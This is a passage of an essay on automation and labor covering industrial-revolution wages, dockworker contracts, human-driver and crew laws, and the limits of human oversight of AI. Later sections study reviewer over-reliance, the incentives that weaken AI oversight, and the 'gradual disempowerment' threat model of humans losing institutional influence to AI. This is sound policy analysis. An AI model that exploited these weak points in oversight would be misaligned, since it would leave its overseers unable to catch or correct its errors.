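Gregory Clark thinks workers were the main winners of the industrial revolution. In his estimates, real wages grew faster and total output grew more slowly than in the figures Allen uses. Part of the difference comes from the price index used to convert money wages into purchasing power. Allen accepts some of Clark's price data but thinks other parts are worse than the older series, and an index that combines the best of both is closer to the older one. Clark's index also shows a pause in wage growth, though a less severe one.

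Clark's estimate of output in 1801 depends partly on rents, which he took from new leases. Rents were rising during the Napoleonic Wars, so new tenants paid more than existing ones. Allen argues that Clark therefore overestimated output in 1801 and underestimated growth after that date.

Nicholas Crafts raises a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but he finds that labor's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers make become cheaper relative to the goods they buy. In an invented example, a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth a year, which sells for £30, and he earns half. With a better loom he makes 150 yards, but the price of cloth falls by a third, so his output still sells for £30 and he still earns £15. If the price of bread hasn't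 changed, he can buy no more of it. His employer's share hasn't grown either, and the gain has gone to whoever buys cloth.

Crafts argues that economists should not use this period as an example of rapid labor-saving technology greatly reducing the labor share. If he is right, slowing the adoption of machines would have been a poor remedy for low wages, because employers were not keeping the gains. Cheaper food would have helped more, but Britain taxed imported grain until 1846.

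The disagreement also affects which lessons apply to AI. In Allen's model, the labor share recovers because machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other (the elasticity of substitution is below 1), so labor becomes the scarce input as capital builds up. If AI can replace people easily and the elasticity is above 1, more capital still raises wages in this kind of model, but the labor share keeps falling.

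### What delay could have cost later generations

Guilds, associations of craftsmen that controlled who could practice a trade in a town, resisted machines more systematically than rioters did. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that such resistance held back innovation in much of continental Europe, and that Britain industrialized first partly because its guilds were weak and its government usually sided with inventors. Guild rules resemble modern policy more than riots do, since officials enforced them for long periods. But guilds acted for their own members and often kept out other workers as well as machines.

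In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente explain why guild resistance collapsed earlier in some places. A guild that keeps a machine out of its town protects its members' incomes as long as customers have nowhere else to buy. If a nearby town adopts the machine and sells cheaper cloth, the guild's members lose their customers, so blocking the machine no longer protects their incomes. The three economists argue that competition between towns became strong enough to end guild resistance in England long before it did in China. Their model, fitted to historical data on the distances between cities, roughly reproduces when each country industrialized.

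England and China differed in many other ways, so a model that fits both dates does not prove that guilds caused the gap. S. R. Epstein argued that guilds also helped technology spread, because they organized apprenticeships and their members carried skills from town to town.

Real wages grew by about 1.35% a year between 1840 and 1900, according to Allen's figures. If resistance had delayed machines in general and set wages back by ten years, a worker in 1880 would have earned about an eighth less, and the same would have been true in every other year while that growth lasted. Delaying only the machines that barely saved money, such as many of the threshing machines of 1830, would have cost far less. No English policy made that distinction. The Tudor ban covered one machine regardless of how much it saved, and from 1809 Parliament left the choice to employers.

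## Dockworkers' agreements on port machinery

American dockworkers have been able to bargain openly over machines, which the croppers of 1812 could not do. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represents dockworkers on the West Coast, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents those on the East and Gulf coasts. In 1960, the ILWU accepted new machinery in return for money and job security. The ILA's current contract, which runs to 2030, bans some machines and requires employers to staff others.

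### The West Coast bargain of 1960

Before containers, dockworkers moved most cargo piece by piece, and union rules limited how employers could organize the work. The rules set the number of men in a gang and the size of each winch load. Some also required dockworkers to handle the same cargo more than once.

The union gave up many of these rules in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which it signed with the Pacific Maritime Association, the West Coast employers' group. Employers no longer had to hire "unnecessary men" and could use labor-saving devices, as long as they did not overwork or endanger anyone. If the two sides disagreed on how many workers a new method needed, the employer's number applied until they settled the dispute.

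In return, the employers paid $29 million into a fund for the workers, starting with $1.5 million and adding $5 million a year for five and a half years. The money paid for retirement and other benefits, and for a guaranteed number of hours' pay each week. The agreement also let the union and the employers jointly require older men to retire early.

To use invented numbers, if the guarantee was 35 hours a week and new machines cut a man's work to 28, the fund would pay him for the other seven hours. It would pay nothing if his hours fell because less cargo was coming through the port. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits shrank in proportion, so the employers knew the most they would have to pay.

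The employers made the payment in exchange for the union's consent to faster mechanization. They owed the same amount however many workers they replaced, so the payment, unlike an automation tax, gave them no reason to keep any particular worker.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in a 1979 book quoted by Air Freight News that membership had declined, but nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. Fairley was hardly neutral, and a count of layoffs leaves out the young men who would have become dockworkers if the union had not shrunk. Growing trade can also hide the effect of machines on jobs. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that whether trade is growing or shrinking when automation arrives may matter more for jobs than the automation itself.

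The agreement did not settle the matter for good. In July 1971, 15,000 West Coast dockworkers began their first coastwide strike in 23 years, partly over which work belonged to them and how much pay employers would guarantee. But the union never returned to a general ban on machines. Later contracts also allowed automation, according to a letter from the Pacific Maritime Association (2019). CBS News lists three fully automated container terminals in the United States, all in Los Angeles or Long Beach.

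### Guaranteed income and container royalties

On the East Coast, the best-known protection was a guaranteed annual income. Under the contract that began in 1964, New York employers promised eligible dockworkers 1,600 hours of pay a year, and the union let employers reduce gangs from 20 men to 17. The next contract raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. A man who turned up for hiring but found too little work received the difference.

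This promise was riskier for employers than the West Coast fund, because its cost grew as machines took over more work. If 1,000 men each found only 1,000 hours of work in a year, the employers owed them pay for 1,080,000 hours they had not worked. The employers raised the money through charges on cargo, which made the port more expensive to use.

The ILA also won a charge on containers. Dockworkers used to handle each crate and sack, but a factory or warehouse can pack a container far from the port. The *Master Contract*, the ILA's current agreement with USMX, the East and Gulf coast employers' alliance, still includes three royalties, dating from 1960, 1971 and 1977, of $1 per ton each on containers that union members neither pack nor unpack. The money supplements wages and pays for health care.

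These royalties work much like an automation tax, but they are too small to save the old jobs. The royalty on a container with ten tons of cargo is $30, which pays for about 33 minutes of one dockworker's time at the current top rate of $54 an hour. Packing ten tons by hand takes far longer. The royalties therefore did little to slow the adoption of containers, but they gave dockworkers a share of the savings for decades.

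Competition limits how high such charges can go. Under an earlier contract, royalties and related charges came to $5.10 a ton on most routes. Both sides agreed that the charges made it harder for carriers that used ILA members to compete for some cargo, and from 2015 they cut the total to 55 cents a ton on Caribbean routes through many southern ports.

### The 2024 strike and the new contract

In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days. The dispute covered 45,000 dockworkers at ports that handle more than half of US ocean imports, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday*. President Biden declined to use his legal power to seek a court order suspending the strike. The union went back to work after the employers offered a large pay rise, and the two sides gave themselves until January 15 to agree on automation.

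The dockworkers' union and employers already agreed on a ban on full automation, which dates from their 2018 contract. LaRocco (2025) reported in *Reality Check* that the dispute was mainly about rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in the yard, such as those in Virginia and at Bayonne, New Jersey. Employers called the cranes semi-automated. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, replied in a statement published by SupplyChainBrain that 95% of the cranes' work was fully automated.

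President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union after meeting its president, Harold Daggett (Fortune, 2025). The two sides reached a deal in January, a week before the deadline. Nearly 99% of voting members approved it (Schuler, *Done Deal*, 2025).

The contract still bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans cranes that load and unload ships by remote control. Employers may install more yard cranes, including remotely operated ones, but an operator must control their movements. When the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time, each crane needs its own operator.

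Before buying any other new technology, an employer must notify the union. The two sides then have 120 days to negotiate locally. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The process can take seven months, not counting hearings. An employer that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labor.

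| | West Coast, 1960 | East and Gulf coasts, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor-saving machines | Allowed | Full automation banned, other machines allowed after agreement or arbitration |
| During a dispute over staffing | The employer's plan applies | The employer has to wait |
| Main protection | A $29 million fund for guaranteed pay and benefits | Jobs that come with the new machines |

An arbitrator can approve partial automation, so the union has no permanent veto over it. But the rule of one operator per crane removes much of the saving on wages. Employers now have reason to buy a yard crane mainly for its other advantages, such as stacking more containers on the same land. The rule discourages so-so automation, but also machines that would save a great deal of labor.

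Top pay rises 62% over the six years, from $39 an hour to $63. The raise also makes machines more attractive once the ban expires, because the savings from automation depend heavily on local labor costs, as a study reported by Freight News found. The union seems aware of the danger. In August 2026, Harold Daggett urged members to move more containers per hour to counter the threat of automation, according to the International Longshoremen's Association's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026).

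### Are automated ports better?

Employers argue that US ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates questions for Congress, compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ports in *Port Infrastructure* (2024). Four of the US ports and nine of the foreign ones used automated cranes or vehicles. But the foreign ports handled more cargo, which makes it easier to recover the cost of automation. They also moved more containers from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks and trains.

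GAO found no usable data on what automation had achieved, so it based its findings on interviews with 34 ports, companies, unions and other organizations. Most said automation could increase capacity. A few said automated equipment moved containers more slowly than conventional equipment, and two terminal operators reported this was still true after several years. Automated cranes can also stop working in fog or rain that a human operator could see through.

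These accounts are compatible because a terminal that stacks containers more densely can store more on the same land even if each crane works more slowly. The extra capacity is valuable in a crowded port with no room to expand, but much less so where land is cheap.

The machines are expensive too. A few ports and operators told GAO that recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment may be worn out. In such cases, a ban costs the port little. Research by Genís Majoral and colleagues, summarized in ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency*, found that the available evidence points to lower productivity at automated terminals, though they expect better technology to change this. Automation remains uncommon. In 2025, 76 of about 850 sizable terminals worldwide used some form of it, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's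 *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*.

Accounts from two US terminal operators, reported by GAO, show how much automation's effect on jobs depends on growth. One operator built an automated terminal on empty land next to its existing site. The equipment needed fewer workers, but the port handled so much more cargo that it gained hundreds of jobs. The other spent ten years automating existing terminals. It doubled its capacity and reported the highest productivity in the country, but it employed fewer dockworkers and more skilled technicians, and its labor costs rose. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study commissioned by the ILWU found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 600.

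Software has a better record than automated cranes. Most of the people GAO interviewed said that tools such as automatic gates, which read a truck's details as it arrives, improved performance. At some ports, a clerk still checks the information, but from an office rather than among thousands of trucks a day. The East Coast contract covers software as well as machines, and only minor changes that do not reduce staffing or hours can skip the long procedure. Its main drawback may therefore be delays to AI scheduling and similar tools, rather than the ban on driverless vehicles.

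Limiting automation may also make ports less safe. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month but had none in the months after it installed automated cranes. A few months at one terminal prove little, but keeping people away from heavy machinery plainly removes some dangers. A rule that only required an operator for each crane would preserve much of this benefit, because the operator could work remotely, but the ban on remote control rules that out for the cranes that serve ships.

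### Why the employers gave in

Dockworkers could win these terms because a strike quickly becomes expensive and employers cannot easily replace them. Fortune reported that economists expected a second East Coast strike to start damaging the economy if it lasted much more than a week. Importers cannot wait long for parts or holiday goods, and training a crane operator takes time.

The ILA's contract also covers ports from Maine to Texas, so an importer cannot avoid an ILA strike in Savannah by sending a ship to Charleston, whereas a medieval guild lost its power when customers could buy from the next town. Some cargo can go through the West Coast instead, but the journey is longer.

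A dispute at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in November 2026 showed that a small group of workers can have this kind of power. About 250 security guards threatened to strike over a new contract, not over automation. They made up about 2% of the ILWU's workforce at the two ports but worked at terminals that handle 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's. Schuler (2026) explained in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port* that thousands of other dockworkers might have refused to cross the guards' picket lines. Reuters reported in *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal* (2026) that the two sides reached a tentative deal on November 21.

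Automation threatens dockworkers' bargaining power as well as their jobs. A strike does less damage to a terminal that can keep running with a few supervisors, so each round of automation makes it harder for the union to win good terms in the next. A union may therefore reasonably refuse a machine even when the employer offers to compensate every worker it displaces.

### Who paid

Employers made the payments, but they could pass much of the cost on to the companies that ship goods, and those companies could pass it on to consumers. At $5.10 a ton, the charge on a ten-ton container is $51, or about one cent a pair if the container holds 5,000 pairs of shoes. Millions of people each pay an amount that is easy to overlook, and few of them have any reason to fight it, while a long strike or a congested port costs them far more.

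Some of the people who pay to support dockworkers earn less than the dockworkers do. Full-time registered ILWU members earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The association represents the employers, and its figure excludes casual workers, who get only the jobs that registered members do not fill.

Workers with less secure positions got less from the agreements. The 1960 pay guarantee covered only fully registered men. A second group, known as B men, got work after the registered men and could not claim the new benefits, according to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. People who were never hired on the docks because the workforce was shrinking received nothing.

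The new East Coast contract is better for later entrants. Someone hired since October 2026 starts at $30 an hour, while an experienced colleague earns $54, but the new worker can reach the top rate after four years with at least 800 hours of work in each. The contract also requires operators for new cranes. Unlike a payment to existing members, this keeps some jobs open for people who have not yet been hired.

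### Workers exposed to AI

A customer-support team of fifty has little of the dockworkers' bargaining power. If it strikes, the company can send queries to a contractor abroad or to an AI system, and most customers can wait a day for an answer. A strike may speed up the replacement by giving the company a reason to test the AI. The team's best chance to bargain comes earlier, while the company still needs its help to train the system.

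Most such workers also have no union, since only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to one. Even a strong union would not necessarily help the young people who have been hurt most so far, because people a company never hired are not members and cannot vote on a contract. An agreement like the one in 1960 would protect current employees and let the department shrink as people left.

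Hollywood's screenwriters are the best-known exception. They struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI in their contract with the major studios. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. It also cannot treat an AI draft as the original work to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

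These terms mainly prevent a studio from using AI to turn a well-paid writing job into a lower-paid rewriting job. They do not ban AI, and they leave room for it to assist writers. The writers had to strike for almost five months to win them, compared with three days for the dockworkers, partly because studios had finished films and shows to release. The writers' contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so a new company that makes videos with AI and employs no union writers can ignore it. By contrast, a shipping company that wants to unload in New York still needs the ILA.

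## Laws that require a human driver, crew member or reviewer

A law can make every company in an industry keep a person in the job, while a union contract binds only the companies that sign it. Supporters of such laws usually promise that they will save workers' jobs and protect the public by keeping someone who can notice trouble and stop it. A law that requires a driver in every truck protects drivers' jobs almost by definition, but whether it preserves oversight depends on what the driver does once the truck drives itself.

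### Driverless trucks

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator inside any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more, from large delivery vans to 40-ton tractor-trailers. According to New India Abroad's *California adopts new rules*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, saying state regulators already had enough authority over the technology. He vetoed the second a year later. Regulators did not allow driverless trucks of that weight at the time, so the bills would mainly have limited what they could permit later.

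California's DMV lifted its ban on autonomous heavy trucks in April 2026. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run them commercially. It must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and the people who drive or assist its trucks remotely must meet licensing and training standards.

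In 2025, Boston city councilors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, including robotaxis.

Congress is considering national rules in a five-year transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill would require a person aboard any automated truck or bus that carries hazardous materials or mainly children. It would also require a driver in the seat of any "Level 3" truck, which drives itself but may need a person to take over. Other trucks could run with nobody aboard once their makers showed they were at least as safe as human-driven ones. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States, and a committee would advise on how many trucks one person can safely handle.

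The bill could also override state laws like the ones Newsom vetoed. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from Rep. Vince Fong's office, describes a federal framework that takes precedence over state requirements for a human driver. Peters and colleagues describe the change more cautiously, as applying existing federal power over state truck-safety laws to automated trucks.

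Some older rules unintentionally require a human. Federal rules require the driver of a broken-down truck to place warning devices on the road within ten minutes, which is impossible if no one is aboard. According to the industry group AVIA, regulators granted a temporary waiver in October 2025 so that automated trucks could flash lights on the cab instead. The House bill would make the waiver permanent.

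The bill had not passed by November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged Congress to abandon it. Obando (2026) reports in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* that the existing transportation programs run only until December 11. Congress is therefore likely to extend them and return to driverless trucks next year.

### Jobs and crashes

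About 2.2 million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in 2018 that automation most threatened about 294,000 of these jobs, all in long-distance driving, because computers handle highways more easily than loading docks and city streets. Fong's office argues that the industry was short of 80,000 drivers in 2021 and will be short of 160,000 by 2030. If so, some driverless trucks would do work that companies can't find drivers for. But the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found in 2019 that the market for truck drivers works much like other labor markets, in which higher pay attracts more workers.

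Requiring a driver aboard removes most of the financial reason to automate a truck. The company still pays the driver's wages, and it can't run the truck around the clock because federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours of driving between breaks of at least 10 hours. The House bill would count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving.

The best safety data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the plausible range for the 85% figure ran from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported 91% fewer serious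 crashes over 127 million miles, through September 2025.

Waymo's employees did this analysis, but others can check the crash count because companies have to report such crashes to the federal government. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, also found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in the same areas. In these cities, a law requiring taxis to have human drivers would probably cause more injuries.

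None of this applies directly to trucks. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 20 times as much as a car and needs much longer to stop. It also spends most of its time on highways, which made up very little of Waymo's driving. Truckers are also harder to outperform than the average motorist, since they are licensed professionals and the average for motorists includes drunk drivers.

Test mileage cannot soon show whether self-driving trucks kill fewer people per mile than human truckers do. Crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,500 people a year in the United States over some 330 billion miles of truck travel, or 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, California's million test miles would produce an average of 0.02 deaths. By a standard approximation (three divided by the human rate), a fleet would have to drive roughly 180 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence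 that its death rate is lower. Regulators will have to decide using data on less serious crashes, simulations and the manufacturers' own safety arguments.

Given this uncertainty, a temporary requirement for a driver is easier to defend than a permanent one. It lets the trucks build up miles with someone who may be able to intervene, though the benefit depends on that person paying attention. California already requires a driver for the first half of testing.

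### Two people on a freight train

The debate over requiring human workers is older on the railroads. Freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s. By the 1990s they had two: an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads later cut crews to one.

In July 2013, a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died in the fires and explosions. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a similar rule in 2024. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind both decisions.

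| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident data | Do not establish that one-person crews are less safe | Still too thin to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits |
| Research on how crews work | Raises issues for railroads to consider, but does not justify a rule | Raises enough concern to justify caution |
| New technology | A rule would hold back automation that prevents human error | Its failures and outages are a reason to keep a second person |
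| Result | No federal minimum, and states may not set one | Two people, unless one would be at least as safe |

By 2024, the agency had learned that some trains had grown to nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% from 2013 to 2022. But it did not show that smaller crews had caused any of that rise, and it named no accident that a second crew member would have prevented. The biggest change was that railroads now had to prove that a one-person crew is as safe, whereas in 2019 supporters of a rule had to prove that it was more dangerous.

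With so little data, the side that has the burden of proof tends to lose. Some of the missing data could have been collected. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration's accident form include the number of people in the controlling cab.

The better evidence for a second crew member comes from accounts of what conductors do. One former engineer told the agency that his conductor had run out onto the front of the locomotive and saved a small child on the track who had not reacted to the horn and bell. Others described conductors who separated cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing, or who set hand brakes while the engineer stayed at the controls. These are physical tasks, often done outside the cab, and they involve much more than watching a machine.

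The rule has been in force since June 2024. Smaller railroads can keep existing one-person operations, and can start new ones that don't carry hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and take certain precautions. The largest railroads need approval based on a risk assessment. In August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority quoted an earlier case: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." The dissenting judge thought the FRA had not adequately explained why it changed its position.

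She also objected to how the agency had counted costs. The agency estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applications and paperwork, and included nothing for wages because the large railroads already use two-person crews. The rule therefore saved few jobs when it took effect. Its main economic effect is to make later cuts harder, but the estimate omits the savings that railroads would give up. The majority considered those savings speculative because a railroad can still apply to use a one-person crew.

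President Trump's administration defended the Biden-era rule, and the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, thanked it for doing so. Trump also supported a bill to write a two-person minimum into law. *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he was seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections when the House committee added the bill to the transportation package by 54 votes to 11. The railroads' trade group, AAR (2026), replied that the package's extra mandates would raise costs without addressing the real causes of accidents. In July, the chair of one of the Senate committees involved was leaning against attaching the rail measure to a short-term extension, according to *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026).

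The same House package would let trucks run with nobody aboard but require two people on a train. A train can do the work of hundreds of trucks, so its crew adds little to the cost of each ton. But the railroads told the FRA that automation could give trucking a labor-cost advantage, and freight is more dangerous to move by road than by rail. Laws that protect workers in one industry can undermine safety in this way, even if each rule looks sensible by itself.

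### Is the person watching?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

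Even conscientious people who supervise a machine commonly accept its output without checking, a tendency called over-reliance. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to most events. When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges plainly showed, these students missed it 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, most of the students followed it.

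Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. The researchers deliberately included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so the results do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice, but they show how much a wrong suggestion can sway an expert who could have read the image correctly.

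People who work with AI may also get worse over time at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill.

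The study was not a randomized trial, and the six-point drop could plausibly be as small as under two points or as large as more than ten. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Even so, the result matters for laws that keep a person as a backup, because that person is needed when the machine fails and may be least prepared then.

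### The price of attention

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to ensure consistent human checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The support company now has an AI write its answers and a person approve them. A careful check catches every mistake but takes effort the reviewer values at 50 cents. The company cannot see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for each answer that turns out to be right. If the AI gets one answer in ten wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the bonus 90% of the time. Careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by only ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5 for a tenth of it to cover the 50 cents of effort.

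If the AI improves to one mistake in a hundred answers, the bonus must be at least $50. The general minimum is *e* / *p*, where *e* is the cost of the effort and *p* is the AI's error rate. A person could write the whole answer for $5, so the company would be better off without the AI or, more likely, without the careful reviewer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite this result as a reason human oversight may become a weaker check on automation.

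The support company could also check who is paying attention by planting errors for reviewers to find. Airport security systems do this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. If the company planted errors in a tenth of its answers, the necessary bonus would fall from $50 to less than $5. It could also dismiss reviewers who kept missing them. But planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and an AI's most harmful errors may be ones that nobody expected.

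A law requiring human review can also save few jobs. If a human agent needs six minutes to answer a query and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to approve an AI's answer, three reviewers can handle the work of 50 agents. If each review takes three minutes, the company needs 25 reviewers. Longer reviews allow real oversight and keep more people employed, but the company has a strong incentive to shorten them.

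### What a law would have to require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make things worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, point to the official who signs off on each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

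His criticism is strongest where an official has a few minutes to approve a computer's score. It applies less to people who have time, authority, their own information and regular practice. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer such errors when they expected to have to justify their performance. In a large Swedish trial, an AI sorted mammograms by risk, and radiologists then made the decisions with its help. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual system, in which two radiologists read each image. The new system required 44% fewer readings, and the share of women called back barely rose. Doctors can evidently still exercise judgment when working with an AI, although in this trial the AI also reduced the time needed from them.

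Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that AI agents require more than a person in the loop. They distinguish between monitoring an agent as it works, steering it, and auditing what it did afterwards. A law that wanted oversight from any of these, and not just a person on the payroll, would have to cover at least:

- **Time.** A limit on how many cases or vehicles one person handles, low enough for a proper check. The House bill asks a committee to recommend such a limit for trucks.
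- **Independent information.** Access to the original evidence, ideally with the person recording a judgment before seeing the AI's.
- **Authority.** The power to stop or overrule the system immediately, with no penalty for the delay.
- **Practice.** Regular work without the AI, and tests of whether the person can still do it.
- **Measurement.** Planted errors, a record of how often people overrule the system, and proof that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

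Meeting these conditions is expensive, and in some jobs it is impossible. A safety driver on an empty highway may go hours with nothing to do and then have perhaps two seconds to react, a problem that no rule about authority or training can fix. For such work, it makes more sense to require strong evidence that the machine is safe, and to keep people for tasks that allow time to think, such as investigating near misses and deciding when to ground a fleet.

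### Machine errors and unlawful orders

All of these experiments measure whether people catch a machine's mistakes. A worker can also act as a check on the employer by refusing an illegal order, which calls for different abilities. If a dispatcher tells a trucker to keep driving after the legal limit of 11 hours, the trucker doesn't need to be vigilant to notice the violation, because the dispatcher gives the order openly. US law protects drivers from being fired for refusing to break safety rules, and if enough of them refuse, the freight doesn't move.

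Over-reliance is therefore not evidence that workers are useless as a check of this kind. Someone who would miss a faulty sensor reading may still refuse to falsify a logbook. Conversely, a very attentive remote supervisor may catch every error the truck makes but be easy to replace with a more compliant colleague.

The number of people also matters more here. Suppose the support company decides to deny refunds that it legally owes. If it has fifty agents, it has to instruct all of them, and any one can refuse or report the instruction to a regulator. If an AI writes the answers, the company can change its instructions with only a few engineers and three reviewers knowing. A law that required only one reviewer would put a human in the loop but leave the company just one reviewer to persuade. To preserve workers' ability to refuse, the law would have to protect those who do from dismissal,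 give them somewhere outside the company to report, and keep enough of them in the work that the company cannot easily bypass them. The claim that soldiers and officials restrain rulers by refusing orders also depends on these conditions, much more than on how well people monitor machines.

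## The argument that human labor keeps governments and firms accountable

A government that wants to do something illegal usually needs soldiers, police officers or clerks willing to carry it out, and a company needs willing employees. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build on this dependence to argue more broadly that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without an AI rebellion or a planned coup. It would be enough for companies and governments to keep choosing AI over people because it is cheaper or faster. If they are right, compensating displaced workers would not prevent this loss of influence.

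The argument has four main steps:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI can remove this need by doing the work of employees, officials and soldiers.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that hold back.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep influence in the others.

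People control institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter even more, though it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. A government funded by income tax, for example, does better when its citizens are healthy and educated. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their people for taxes and military service. Culture has a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading such a belief.

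Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. AI could eventually compete with people in almost all mental work, including deciding what a company buys or how an agency applies a rule. A company that keeps humans making its decisions may then lose customers to faster rivals, and a country that keeps using human soldiers may fear losing a war. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

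The fourth step explains why the usual safeguards might fail. Voters could ask the state to protect them from companies, but companies can use the money they save on wages to lobby and advertise, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state instead supports displaced workers with cash, they come to rely on it as it stops needing them.

The second and third steps are mostly forecasts. Payroll data do not yet show widespread displacement, and organizations change slowly. The first step is about how societies already work, so researchers can test it against history and current politics.

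### Rights without work

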